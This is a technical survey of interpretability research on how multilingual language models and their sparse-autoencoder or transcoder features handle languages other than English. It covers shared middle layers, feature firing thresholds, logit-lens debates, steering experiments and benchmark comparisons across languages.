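To test how the share of English in the training data affects a model, the team trained models from scratch on English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text. Another model was trained on equal parts of the other four languages and no English. The models had either 68 million or 177 million parameters, and the larger ones were trained on about 3.55 billion tokens. If the other four languages divided the remainder equally, the larger model with 90% English was trained on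 about 90 million tokens of Arabic.

The team then trained cross-layer transcoders on these models, the same kind of tool that Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each feature $i$, it took the 100 sequences that activate the feature most and counted how many were in each language. If $q_{i,k}$ is the share in language $k$, the *multilingual score* is the entropy of these shares, the same measure that Andrylie and colleagues applied to firing rates:

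$$H_i = -\sum_k q_{i,k} \ln q_{i,k}$$

A feature with 20 sequences from each of the five languages scores the maximum, $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. A feature with 96 Arabic sequences and one from each of the other four languages scores 0.22. A layer's score is a weighted average over its features.

The score was low in the first layers, peaked in the middle and fell again towards the output. Repeating the calculation on four million tokens instead of the top 100 sequences gave higher scores but mostly the same curve. The curve differed in the first few layers, where many features respond to one particular token and occasionally to unrelated tokens, which makes these features look more multilingual than they are.

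The model trained without English had the same curve, with its peak in layers 5 and 6 of 12 (counting from zero), so a shared middle doesn't require English. The team compared this model with one trained on 20% English, which they called English-dominant although all five of its languages had equal shares. The plot therefore shows that balanced training gives the same curve with or without English, but not what happens to the curve when one language takes up nine tenths of the text.

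The best evidence that the models share features across languages comes from graphs of individual predictions. Even when 90% of the training data was English, prompts such as "I prefer drinking tea to drinking" activated shared groups of features in the middle layers in all five languages. The models also remained competitive at predicting text in the smaller languages, though increasing the share of English sometimes made them slightly worse. To predict prepositions and articles, however, the models relied on features specific to one language, for example when completing "It was a piece" or "J'ai bu une tasse".

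The team also reports that between 77% and 84% of the features specific to another language are also specific to English, and that this share rises with the proportion of English in the training text. These numbers are hard to interpret because the stated definition counts a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if exactly half of its sequences were in each, which can't be true of four features in five.

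### Weak features and wrong answers

Despite the shared middle layers, the models did better in English, even when trained on equal amounts of every language. The team attributes this gap to late-layer features that respond too weakly, weak groups of features in the middle layers, and tokenisation that breaks words into fragments.

In one test, the model had to give the opposite of "men". Two groups of features pushed it towards different answers: one represents the pair men and women and favours "women", while the other copies "men" from the prompt. When English made up 90% of the training data, the first group was missing from the Arabic graph and the model answered incorrectly. The group appeared in Arabic when English was reduced to 50%.

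A group of features can carry the right information and still lose this competition because it is too weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in English the first group adds 3 to the score of "women" and the copying group adds 2 to the score of "men". Considering only these two words, the model gives "women" a probability of $e^3/(e^3+e^2) \approx 73\%$. If the first group is half as strong in Arabic and copying is unchanged, "women" drops to 38% and the model answers "men".

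Another test asked what football, cycling and baseball all are. The model trained on equal shares of each language failed only in Arabic. The features for answering "sports" were present but weak, which the team connects to Arabic words being split into many tokens. Across languages, the more finely the tokeniser splits words, the weaker the link from the tokens to the features that produce the answer, with a correlation of −0.82. This correlation doesn't establish that the splitting is the cause, because it covers only five languages, which also differ in script and grammar.

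The team tested its explanation by strengthening the weak group. It added the directions of the group's features to the residual stream, multiplied by an adjustable factor $\alpha$:

$$\mathbf{v} = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{d}_i$$

The study turned down the copying group at the same time, trying factors from 1 to 30 for the first group and from −30 to −1 for the copying group. In every failed example it examined, at least one setting produced the right answer.

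This shows that the later layers can produce the Arabic word if the signal is strong enough, but it is weaker evidence that low activation caused the original mistake. The team picked the features by hand from their descriptions, and strongly amplifying features for "women" while suppressing those for "men" would probably produce "women" even if the mistake had another cause. A stricter test would raise the features only to their level in English.

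The group missing in Arabic could reflect a fault in the model or in the transcoder, which is a learned dictionary and can miss things too. The wrong answer points to the model, because a transcoder used only to observe the model can't make it answer "men". But the transcoder may still exaggerate the problem by showing a weak group as absent.

### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

The team also looked for weaknesses by training a multilingual model further on one language (Arabic, Chinese or German) and examining which features changed. If training on Arabic mostly alters one part of the model, that part may have limited the model's performance in Arabic.

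Two separately trained dictionaries can't be compared feature by feature, as Cohere Labs pointed out about the regional versions of Tiny Aya. The team avoided this by continuing to train the original transcoder on the fine-tuned model's activations, so that each feature started from its old position. It then measured the cosine similarity between a feature's direction before and after:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_i') = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_i'}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_i'\|}$$

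A value of 1 means the direction stayed the same, and 0 means the new direction is at right angles to the old one. The team counted features below 0.5 as strongly changed.

Most of these features were in the last layers, and those in the final layer consistently made words of the target language more likely. Their directions also became longer, which the team takes as a sign of stronger activation. The first layer hardly changed. Features in other early layers became better at putting words together in Arabic and German but worse in Chinese. The team speculates that the model memorises more in Chinese and relies less on rules.

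So the model apparently had much of what it needed in the middle layers, and gained most from better links between those layers and the words of the language. But late layers are closest to the output, so they may change most in any fine-tuning, whether or not they caused the problem. Fine-tuning the same model on more English would be a useful control. If the late layers changed just as much, the pattern would do little to explain why the model does worse in other languages.

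These models are also hundreds of times smaller than Llama 2's largest version. The team saw similar patterns in Llama 3.2 1B, using a smaller dictionary, but notes that models with more than 10 billion parameters may work differently. If weak late-layer signals do occur in larger models, they would help explain why Karne's features missed Serbian Cyrillic most often near the output of Gemma 3 27B, because a feature with a learned threshold outputs zero when its signal is below that threshold.

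### Whether models work in English internally

A model trained mostly on English might translate everything into English, process it in English and translate the answer back. A feature learned from English text would then have a good chance of firing on French, because the model would have turned the French into something close to English.

The early evidence for this came from the *logit lens*, which converts the vector at a middle layer into word scores as if it had already passed through the last layer. For a vector $\mathbf{h}$ and the model's output matrix $W_U$, the probabilities are

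$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\mathbf{h})$$

Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens, which decodes a model's intermediate layers into words, to Llama 2 in 2024. When the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers decoded to "flower" and only the last ones to "花". In the 80-layer version, the first 40 layers decoded to nothing sensible. English was more probable than Chinese from about layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese was more probable in the last ten. The pattern was similar when the model filled in a missing word.

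Wendler and colleagues measured how much of an internal vector in Llama 2 points towards words of any language. The share was small in the middle layers and rose abruptly in the last ones. They proposed that the middle layers work with concepts, not that the model translates into English. They suggested that these concepts lie closer to English words than to others because English dominated training.

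An invented example with two dimensions shows how this could happen. The first dimension measures how "flowery" a vector is, and the second runs from English (negative) to Chinese (positive). The output vector for "flower" is $(1, -0.5)$ and the one for "花" is $(0.6, 0.5)$, because the model has learned a tighter link between the concept and the English word. A middle layer holds $(4, 0)$, which represents the concept without any language. The scores are 4 for "flower" and 2.4 for "花", so between these two words the logit lens gives English 83%, even though the vector contains no English. Later layers move the vector to $(4, 3)$. The scores become 2.5 and 3.9, and Chinese leads with 80%.

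In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that English plays a stronger role. They had four models write 720 sentences and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the middle layers. In Mandarin, this happened for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, the model designed for the most languages. English equivalents were common for nouns and verbs but, in Llama and Aya, rare for words such as articles and prepositions. For example, when Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat, the words for water, lake and sun appeared in English first, but "du" and "le" did not.

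They also steered the models towards topics, such as animals, by adding a vector computed from sentences about the topic. Vectors from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing. Schut and colleagues reason that if concepts were independent of language, vectors from every language should work equally well.

A model that has read far more English may produce cleaner vectors from English sentences, even if all languages share the same concepts. In experiments on EuroLLM, however, when Körner and colleagues inserted a concept taken from English alone, it worked no better for Chinese or Russian output than an average over other languages, and sometimes worse. The average had an advantage because combining dozens of language pairs removes noise, but English was clearly not necessary.

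The model trained without any English still formed middle layers shared across languages, so sharing doesn't depend on translation into English. A model trained mostly on English may nevertheless have middle layers that lean towards English, and the small models trained with more English couldn't show whether this happens.

Much of the disagreement may come from the measurement methods. Bayazit and colleagues applied three methods to the same vectors: the logit lens; a tuned lens, which is trained to convert each layer's vectors into the form expected at the last layer; and a statistical model that compares a vector with typical vectors for text in each language. The logit lens gave much more weight to English than the other two. In Llama 3.1, for instance, it still strongly indicated English in layers where the statistical model already favoured the prompt's language. In Apertus, the most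 multilingual model, both methods found little English in the late layers.

Both alternatives can bias the result. The tuned lens learns to predict the final output, so it may skip over an English stage. Wendler and colleagues decided against it for this reason. The statistical model learns from text in each language, so it may mostly detect the text the language model has just processed. As Bayazit and colleagues point out, nobody can observe the "true" internal language, so we can't tell which method is right.

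Some models visibly use English. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes tests of four AI agents that could call a translation tool. When the researchers removed the tool and compared answers of similar length, the agents that had relied on it most became less consistent across languages. When told to reason in the language of the task, models complied less than 1% of the time. However, this habit in what the models write could exist whatever their middle layers look like.

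Whether a feature activates in both languages depends mainly on whether the French and English sentences produce nearly the same vector, and much less on whether that vector is close to English words. A shared concept whose vector is closer to English words than to French ones could still activate the same feature in both languages if the French text produces it strongly enough.

### The order in which language and content appear

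Qian and Scherrer's patching experiments avoid some of these problems because they change the model's vectors and observe what it writes. To separate language from content, Qian and Scherrer compared four replacements for the last-token vector of a failed translation, each made at one layer and only for the first token of the answer:

- the vector from a successful translation of the same sentence
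- the vector from a successful translation of an unrelated sentence
- the average vector over all successful translations
- the original vector plus the average difference between successful and failed runs

Only the first contains the content of the sentence. If all four have the same effect, the effect can't depend on content.

In Gemma 3 4B, all four raised the score against the correct English translation by similar amounts at first: 6 to 8 points at layer 15 and 28 to 32 points at layer 16. Only at layer 17 did the vector from the same sentence pull ahead of the one from an unrelated sentence, by 36 points to 32. The same order, with the final language settled last, held in two other models with different tokenisers and designs:

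| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Default English appears | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content appears | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Final language settled | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The steps were less sharp in Llama, where the push towards English built up over layers 10 to 13 and content already made a small difference at layer 13.

The logit lens gave a similar timeline in Gemma. When the model translated from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, English function words had about 1% of the probability at layer 16 and 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% near the final layer. So the lens can detect a real signal, at least for the default output language.

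But Wendler and colleagues' explanation doesn't easily account for this order. If English appeared only because concepts lie close to English words, it should appear at the same layer as the content. In Qian and Scherrer's experiments, English appeared one layer earlier, and a vector from an unrelated sentence produced it just as well. A model may therefore be biased towards English in two ways: it has a general tendency to answer in English, and its concepts lie closer to English words.

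A one-layer gap is small, and the experiments cover only the last token of the prompt. The sentence's content must already be present at the earlier tokens where the model processed it, and may reach the last token slightly after the push towards English does. Qian and Scherrer therefore describe their layers as the points where information becomes available at that token, which may not be where the model computes it.

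The late choice of language may also help explain the Serbian results. Gemma 3 4B settles on the final language about 70% of the way through its layers. If the 27B model does so at a similar depth, it would settle around layer 44 of 62. Karne tested only one layer after that point, layer 53, where the gap between the two scripts was widest. Perhaps the features there compete with the model's preparation to write in a particular language and script. Nobody has tested this, but running Karne's sentences through the layers between 40 and 53 would show whether the gap widens suddenly or gradually.

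## Causes in the feature dictionary: English training text and the firing threshold

A model can represent living rooms as clearly in French as in English even when the sparse autoencoder's living-room feature stays at zero on French text. In that case, the sparse autoencoder causes the gap. The feature's direction may mix the meaning with the English words for it. French text would then match only the meaning, and the resulting signal may be too weak to pass the firing threshold.

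### How an English feature misses French

The following example is invented. It uses three perpendicular directions of length 1 in the residual stream: $\mathbf{c}$ for the meaning "living room", $\mathbf{u}$ for its English wording and $\mathbf{v}$ for its French wording. Sentences that mention a living room produce the vectors

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{English}} = \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{x}_{\text{French}} = \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{v}$$

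and nearly all other sentences have nothing along these directions. The model has no gap here, because $\mathbf{c}$ is equally strong in both languages.

A dictionary trained only on English text could rebuild $\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{u}$ from two features, one for the meaning and one for the wording. But a single feature with direction $\mathbf{d} = (\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{u})/\sqrt{2}$ rebuilds it just as exactly, and the sparsity penalty is half as large because only one feature fires. As long as the meaning and the English wording occur together, nothing in the training text favours separate features.

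If the encoder uses the same direction, the feature's scores are

$$\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{\text{English}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.41, \qquad \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{\text{French}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

With a threshold of 1, the feature fires in English and is silent in French.

Lowering the threshold would cause false positives in English. The sentence "she had a living to earn and no room to spare" contains the words without the meaning. If the model represents it as $\mathbf{u}$ alone, it also scores 0.71, so with a threshold of 0.5 the feature would fire on it as well as on the French sentence.

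The sparsity penalty has a similar effect. When this feature fires with activation $a$, it reduces the squared reconstruction error by $a^2$, which is 2 for the English sentence and 0.5 for the French one. If each active feature adds $\lambda$ to the loss, then for any $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 2, firing lowers the total loss for the English sentence but not for the French one.

A linear probe has no such threshold. If we use the score $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ directly, French sentences about living rooms get 0.71 and other French sentences get 0, so the AUC is 1. The feature's threshold reduces every French score to 0, which lowers the AUC to 0.5. A probe can therefore separate translated sentences perfectly while a feature with the same direction does no better than chance.

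This could partly explain why dense probes did better than features on translated phrases in the experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, who used feature activations after the threshold. Computing the AUC of the living-room feature's pre-activations on the same French prompts would test this explanation. If the AUC rose to about 0.99, the threshold would be the cause, but if it stayed near 0.64, the direction itself would be wrong for French.

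Real features seem close enough to their thresholds for this to matter. The typical active feature that Karne measured in Gemma 3 27B would fall below its threshold if it lost half its strength, as in the example.

### Why French training text may not be enough

Adding French text to the dictionary's training data may not produce a shared feature for $\mathbf{c}$, because the dictionary can instead learn another feature with direction $(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{v})/\sqrt{2}$, which scores 1.41 in French and 0.71 in English. Every sentence about a living room can then still be reconstructed exactly with only one active feature, whereas a shared feature would have to fire together with another feature for the wording.

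With a separate feature for French, the English one would still miss every French sentence.

Sharing a feature across languages becomes useful when there are more wordings than available features. Suppose the concept of a living room has ten equally common wordings, one in each of ten languages. A sentence that no feature covers leaves a squared error of 2. A shared feature along $\mathbf{c}$ recovers the meaning but loses the wording, which leaves a squared error of 1.

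| What the dictionary contains | Number of features | Average number active | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature for each of the ten wordings | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Features for four of the wordings | 4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Features for three wordings and a shared one for the other seven | 4 | 1 | 0.7 |

When the dictionary has only four features, it does better if one of them is shared, provided that $\lambda$ is below about 0.8. Sharing has no benefit when ten features are available.

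The balance of languages also affects which feature the dictionary learns. Suppose there is room for only one feature, and a share $p$ of all mentions are in English. A feature for the English wording leaves an average error of $2(1-p)$, while a shared feature leaves 1. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the shared feature is better only if fewer than half the mentions are in English. If 90% are in English, the English feature leaves an error of only 0.2.

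This may help explain why Brinkmann and colleagues found widely shared grammar features in a dictionary trained on largely English text. Even in English, the past tense combines with thousands of verbs, far too many for each combination to have its own feature. A dictionary has to learn a more general feature, which may also work in French. By contrast, a living room has one usual name in English, so a single feature can cover both the meaning and the name.

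### Composed features and absorption

A feature such as the one along $\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{u}$ is a *composed feature*, a single unit that stands for several things because they often occur together. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (Sin, Huseynov and Zhang, 2025) summarises experiments by Anders and colleagues on small artificial models whose true features were known in advance. The autoencoders consistently learned composed features instead of the true ones, and changing the learning rate or the sparsity penalty made no difference.

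A bigger dictionary may not solve the problem. Google DeepMind considers it plausible that wide dictionaries use some of their extra capacity for frequent combinations of features they already have instead of new ones. The release paper for its newer collection, *Gemma Scope 2* by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), still lists this as an open problem. Composed features are a plausible explanation for the living-room result, but the experiments with artificial models don't show that real dictionaries combine concepts with languages.

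The last row of the table involves a related problem called *feature absorption*, in which a general feature stops firing on cases that a more specific feature already covers. Chanin and colleagues study this problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024), which Kantamneni and colleagues cite among work on the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders.

To see how absorption works, suppose that English has its own living-room feature and the other languages share one. If the shared feature also fired on English, two features would be active where one is enough. The dictionary can prevent this by giving the shared feature the encoder vector $\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{u}$ while its decoder direction stays $\mathbf{c}$:

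$$(\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{u})\cdot(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{u}) = 0, \qquad (\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{u})\cdot(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{v}) = 1$$

The feature now fires on French but not on English. Someone who found it by reading French and German examples would probably label it "living rooms" and have no reason to expect English to be an exception. The reverse can happen if a French wording is common enough to get its own feature. Absorption can therefore keep a feature from firing even when the dictionary has learned a general direction for the concept.

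Rare concepts are harder for a feature dictionary to learn because a feature reduces the total loss in proportion to how often it fires. If the training text mentions living rooms 99 times in English for every mention in French, a French living-room feature reduces the loss only 1/99 as much as the English one. Sin and colleagues also summarise an argument by Demian Till that the L1 penalty favours frequent combinations so strongly that a dictionary may never learn some rare features.

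### What text the public dictionaries learned from

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares public dictionaries, listing the training text of five collections and describing three of the sources as proprietary. The collections' release papers add some detail but rarely give the share of each language.

| Collection | Models | Training text | What is known about the languages |
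|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | The same kind of text as Gemma 1's pretraining data | Predominantly English |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | The same kind of text as Gemma 3's pretraining data | No shares given |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | A sample of the public SlimPajama collection | No shares given |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | In-house pretraining data | No shares given |
| Qwen3-Instruct dictionaries | Chat versions of Qwen3 | FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages | English |

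Gemma Scope has another mismatch because its dictionaries were built for Gemma 2 but trained on text that follows the mix for Gemma 1. Any languages that Google added for Gemma 2 would be underrepresented. The Gemma Scope dictionary that contains the living-room feature, like others of its size, was trained on 8 billion tokens.

Google DeepMind tested these dictionaries on different kinds of text by replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Among the parts of the Pile tested, predictions worsened least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of proceedings from the European Parliament. The researchers suspect that the cause is the dictionaries' mostly English training text. But parliamentary speeches may also be unusual in style, so testing the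 English part of Europarl alone would help.

The training text also affects the firing threshold. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained their dictionaries with TopK, then replaced TopK's ranking with a fixed threshold. They chose the threshold so that the intended number of features would fire on average over the training text. If most of that text is English, the threshold mainly reflects how strongly features respond to English.

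Gemma Scope 2 penalizes features that fire very often, and McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive version of the penalty can eliminate every feature that fires on more than 10% of tokens. In text that is mostly English, a feature meaning "this is English" would fire on most tokens, so the penalty might discourage it. The dictionary would then have to rebuild that part of the vector from other features, perhaps by mixing it into features for concepts. A feature meaning "this is French" would fire too rarely to be penalized. Nobody has tested this, but it would be consistent with the shortage of English-specific features that Wong and colleagues found in Llama.

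Alibaba's Qwen team doesn't give the language mix of the dictionaries' training text in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), but the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says Qwen3 was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. If the dictionaries' training text is a representative sample of that data, it includes far more than English. The Qwen3-Instruct dictionaries are for the same model family but were trained on English web pages, so comparing the two collections on parallel text would be informative. However, the training text would not be the only difference, because Qwen-Scope's Qwen3 dictionaries were made for the base models and the others for the chat versions.

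Two collections of dictionaries used explicitly multilingual training text. Cohere Labs trained its dictionaries for Tiny Aya on 61 languages. EleutherAI trained its dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B on the multilingual RedPajama v2, according to Andrylie and colleagues. In the EleutherAI dictionaries, Andrylie and colleagues found about as many features specific to one language as features shared by several, so multilingual training text evidently doesn't make every feature shared across languages.

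Training a feature dictionary on multilingual text doesn't guarantee good reconstruction either. In their multilingual experiments, Qian and Scherrer found that Gemma Scope 2 reconstructed 90–96% of the residual stream at the layers they studied, Qwen-Scope 45–73% and Llama Scope 26–55%. Qwen-Scope's result was poor even though its dictionaries were probably trained on many languages. The dictionaries also differed in size and in the number of active features. Qwen-Scope's had about 65,000 features, with 50 active at a time, while Gemma Scope 2's had 262,000 features.

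### An argument that the model is at fault

Sin and colleagues argue that features activate weakly outside English more because of the model than the dictionary. They compared feature activations in Gemma 2 2B on English phrases with activations on machine translations of those phrases into nine other languages. Average activations were up to 26% lower in the five languages with less training data, such as Hindi and Malayalam, than in the five with more, which included English.

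They also compared the residual-stream vectors directly. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity between an English phrase and its translation was mostly above 0.7, even for the languages with the weakest features. The model also answers questions less well in these languages, so they conclude that its representations of them are probably less robust.

The high similarity fits a fault in the dictionary at least as well. If the vectors are alike and a gap appears only after the encoder, the encoder is an obvious possible cause. In the toy example, the English and French vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, yet the feature fires on the English vector and not on the French one. The model's wrong answers show that it has trouble with some of these languages, but not that this trouble weakens the features.

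Sin and colleagues' choice of phrases also favours English. For each feature, they took English phrases that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum, then translated them. Phrases chosen for such high activation will usually activate the feature less when reworded, even in English. This affects comparisons between English and the other nine languages more than comparisons among those nine.

### English-only and multilingual dictionaries compared

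A better way to separate the two causes is to keep the model fixed and change only the dictionary's training text. A group at Saarland University and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) did this in *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026). For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, they trained one set of dictionaries on English Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia text spread evenly over 21 languages. Both sets use JumpReLU and the same training settings.

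The paper reports 2.1 billion tokens of text for each set, but its appendix describes training runs of 30,000 steps at 4,096 tokens per step, or about 123 million tokens. If the lower figure is correct, each language in the multilingual set contributed about 6 million tokens. A concept that comes up once in a million tokens would then have appeared about six times in French, which is very few examples for learning a feature.

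The researchers tested the dictionaries by steering the language of the model's output. For each language, they averaged the feature activations $\mathbf{f}$ over text in that language and subtracted the average over text in the others. They then added this difference, multiplied by a fixed strength $\alpha$, to the features at one layer:

$$\mathbf{f}' = \mathbf{f} + \alpha\,(\bar{\mathbf{f}}_{\text{target}} - \bar{\mathbf{f}}_{\text{others}})$$

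The prompts asked the model to translate an English sentence from FLORES. For example, an instruction in German would normally lead to a German translation, and the researchers tried to steer the model into Arabic instead. They measured how often the output was in the target language and scored the translations with COMET, a neural network that estimates translation quality. The table gives averages over all pairs of different languages.

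| Model and layer | In target language, English-only | In target language, multilingual | COMET, English-only | COMET, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | 52.2% | 54.4% | 73.2 | 73.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 23 | 21.7% | 24.3% | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 32 | 13.2% | 17.1% | 46.7 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 6 | 68.8% | 54.2% | 36.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13 | 62.1% | 58.2% | 60.4 | 66.3 |
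| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 60.9% | 57.0% | 71.6 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | 21.3% | 24.1% | 62.8 | 68.7 |

At the remaining three layers, steering with either set produced the target language less than 1% of the time.

Training the feature dictionaries on multilingual text improved steering less consistently than the paper concludes. On Gemma the gains were small, and they were almost zero at layer 14, where steering worked best. On Llama the multilingual dictionaries gave better translations at all four layers in the table, but the English-only dictionaries produced the target language more often at three of them. Llama's results were also mixed in a test on summaries of 108 news articles, where the multilingual dictionaries produced the target language 7 percentage points more often at layer 13 but 14 points less often at layer 15.

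Other differences between dictionaries mattered more. At layer 14 of Gemma, the group's English-only dictionary reached a COMET score of 73.2, compared with 61.8 for Gemma Scope, which had seen far more text. The public dictionaries for Llama almost never produced the target language. The researchers blame this partly on English-skewed training text, but their own English-only dictionary did so 62% of the time at the same layer, so English text alone can't explain the failure. Llama Scope's poor reconstruction may explain it better, or the fixed steering strength may not have suited its features.

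The group did find one sign that Llama Scope loses information about languages. They computed a vector for each language, in the same way as for steering, and correlated these vectors with one another. From the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the correlation matrix, they calculated

$$\text{separability} = 1 - \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Separability is zero if all the language vectors lie along a single line, and it rises as they spread out in different directions. At every layer, it was substantially lower in Llama Scope's features than in Llama's residual stream. The model therefore distinguishes languages in ways that this dictionary does not preserve.

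This is only indirect evidence about features that stop firing when text is translated. Steering the output language depends on features that differ between languages, while a monitor needs concept features that stay the same across languages. A dictionary could have excellent features for French and Arabic and still have a living-room feature that fires only on English text. A dictionary trained only on English can also work well for steering if its features fire at different rates in different languages.

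The group has released both sets of dictionaries, so a direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could pick features that fire on English FLORES sentences and count how often they fail to fire on the translations, as Karne did. If features from the multilingual dictionaries failed far less often, the training text would be an important cause. Similar failure rates would suggest that the cause is the model, or that dictionaries learn a separate feature for each wording even when trained on many languages.

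### Training features to match across languages

Reconstruction alone may not favour shared features, so another option is to add a loss term that does. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries this way on solutions to school mathematics problems. Five small models attempted the same problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The researchers kept only the problems that a model had solved correctly in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202 per model.

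For each model and layer, they trained an ordinary TopK dictionary and a *Geometry-Invariant* one on the same activations. The latter has the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \log \frac{\sum_{j \in P_i} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the feature activations of tokens $i$ and $j$, divided by 0.1. $P_i$ contains the other tokens in the training batch that come from the same problem, in any language, and $B$ contains all tokens that have such a partner. The added term is small when tokens from the same problem have similar features and tokens from different problems don't. Bogdanov and Huang set its weight $w$ to 1. (Their formula also includes a tiny constant that prevents a logarithm of zero.)

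In the toy example, this term changes which dictionary is best by giving the shared feature an advantage that reconstruction didn't. The example batch has an English and a French sentence about a living room, and an unrelated sentence that shares no features with either. If English and French have separate living-room features, the two living-room sentences have similarity 0 and the term is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for the English sentence. If the dictionary has features for $\mathbf{c}$, $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ instead, the similarity is 0.5 and the term drops to about 0.007.

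The training data for the ordinary dictionaries included all six languages. In Llama 3.2 3B, two languages shared only 4–6% of their active features on the same problem, as we would expect if multilingual text led to a separate feature for each language. But Bogdanov and Huang matched tokens by counting back from the end of each solution, so the German and English tokens may belong to different steps, which would also reduce the overlap.

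They then tested whether the shared features are interchangeable. While a model processed its solution in one language, they replaced the values of the features active in both languages with the values from the other language. They measured how much this changed the model's next-token prediction and divided the change by the number of features replaced. A smaller change per feature means the features function more similarly in both languages.

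| Model | Active features shared in the ordinary dictionary | Layers where the new loss made features more interchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |

The new loss made the features look more alike across languages at nearly every layer, but it made them more interchangeable at only 39 of 78. So high feature overlap between two languages doesn't establish that a feature has the same effect in both.

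Bogdanov and Huang suggest that the method works best where languages already share a moderate number of features. At layers with 15–60% sharing, it succeeded 20 times out of 24. But all 20 successes were in the two Qwen models and all four failures in Phi. The Qwen models also succeeded at every layer outside that range. Something else about the Qwen models could therefore explain the pattern just as well.

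Feature overlap varied between models and was very high in Gemma, but about 90% of Gemma's features were shared even between *different* problems. At one layer, replacing feature values with those from an unrelated problem disturbed the ordinary dictionary's output slightly less than using values from the same problem in another language. Most of these shared features probably have little to do with what the problem is about.

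Among the most consistently shared features at four layers, the researchers found ones for the full stop after an answer, the verb in "the answer is" and the start of a reasoning step. These are closer to the grammar features of Brinkmann and colleagues than to a feature for living rooms. The closer match across languages also came with higher reconstruction error, typically 1.5 to 2 times that of the ordinary dictionaries and more than four times at one layer.

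Researchers don't yet know whether this loss would make a concept feature fire more reliably on translations. The loss treats every token from the same problem as a match, so a token about the price of eggs counts as similar to one about the number of hens. Parallel sentences would give a more precise signal, and researchers could then measure miss rates on sentences left out of the dictionary's training data.

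## Performance outside English, and whether feature activity tracks it

A feature that doesn't activate on Malayalam text matters more if the model also gives worse answers in Malayalam. The best current models answer translated exam questions almost as well in other languages as in English, but they are still much worse at translation for languages with little text online.

### Exam scores in 15 languages

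Global-MMLU extends MMLU, the broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to 42 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists the scores of its current models in 15 of them, each as a percentage of the same model's score in English. This is a selection:

| Model | Spanish | German | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
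| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

Fable 5.2 scores almost as well in other languages as in English, even in Yoruba, a West African language. Haiku 5.5 loses 13% of its English score in Yoruba. If it answered 90% of the questions correctly in English, it would answer about 78% correctly in Yoruba, so its error rate would more than double, from 10% to 22%. All four models were tested at the highest reasoning effort setting, and the gap may be larger at the lower settings people use for quick answers.

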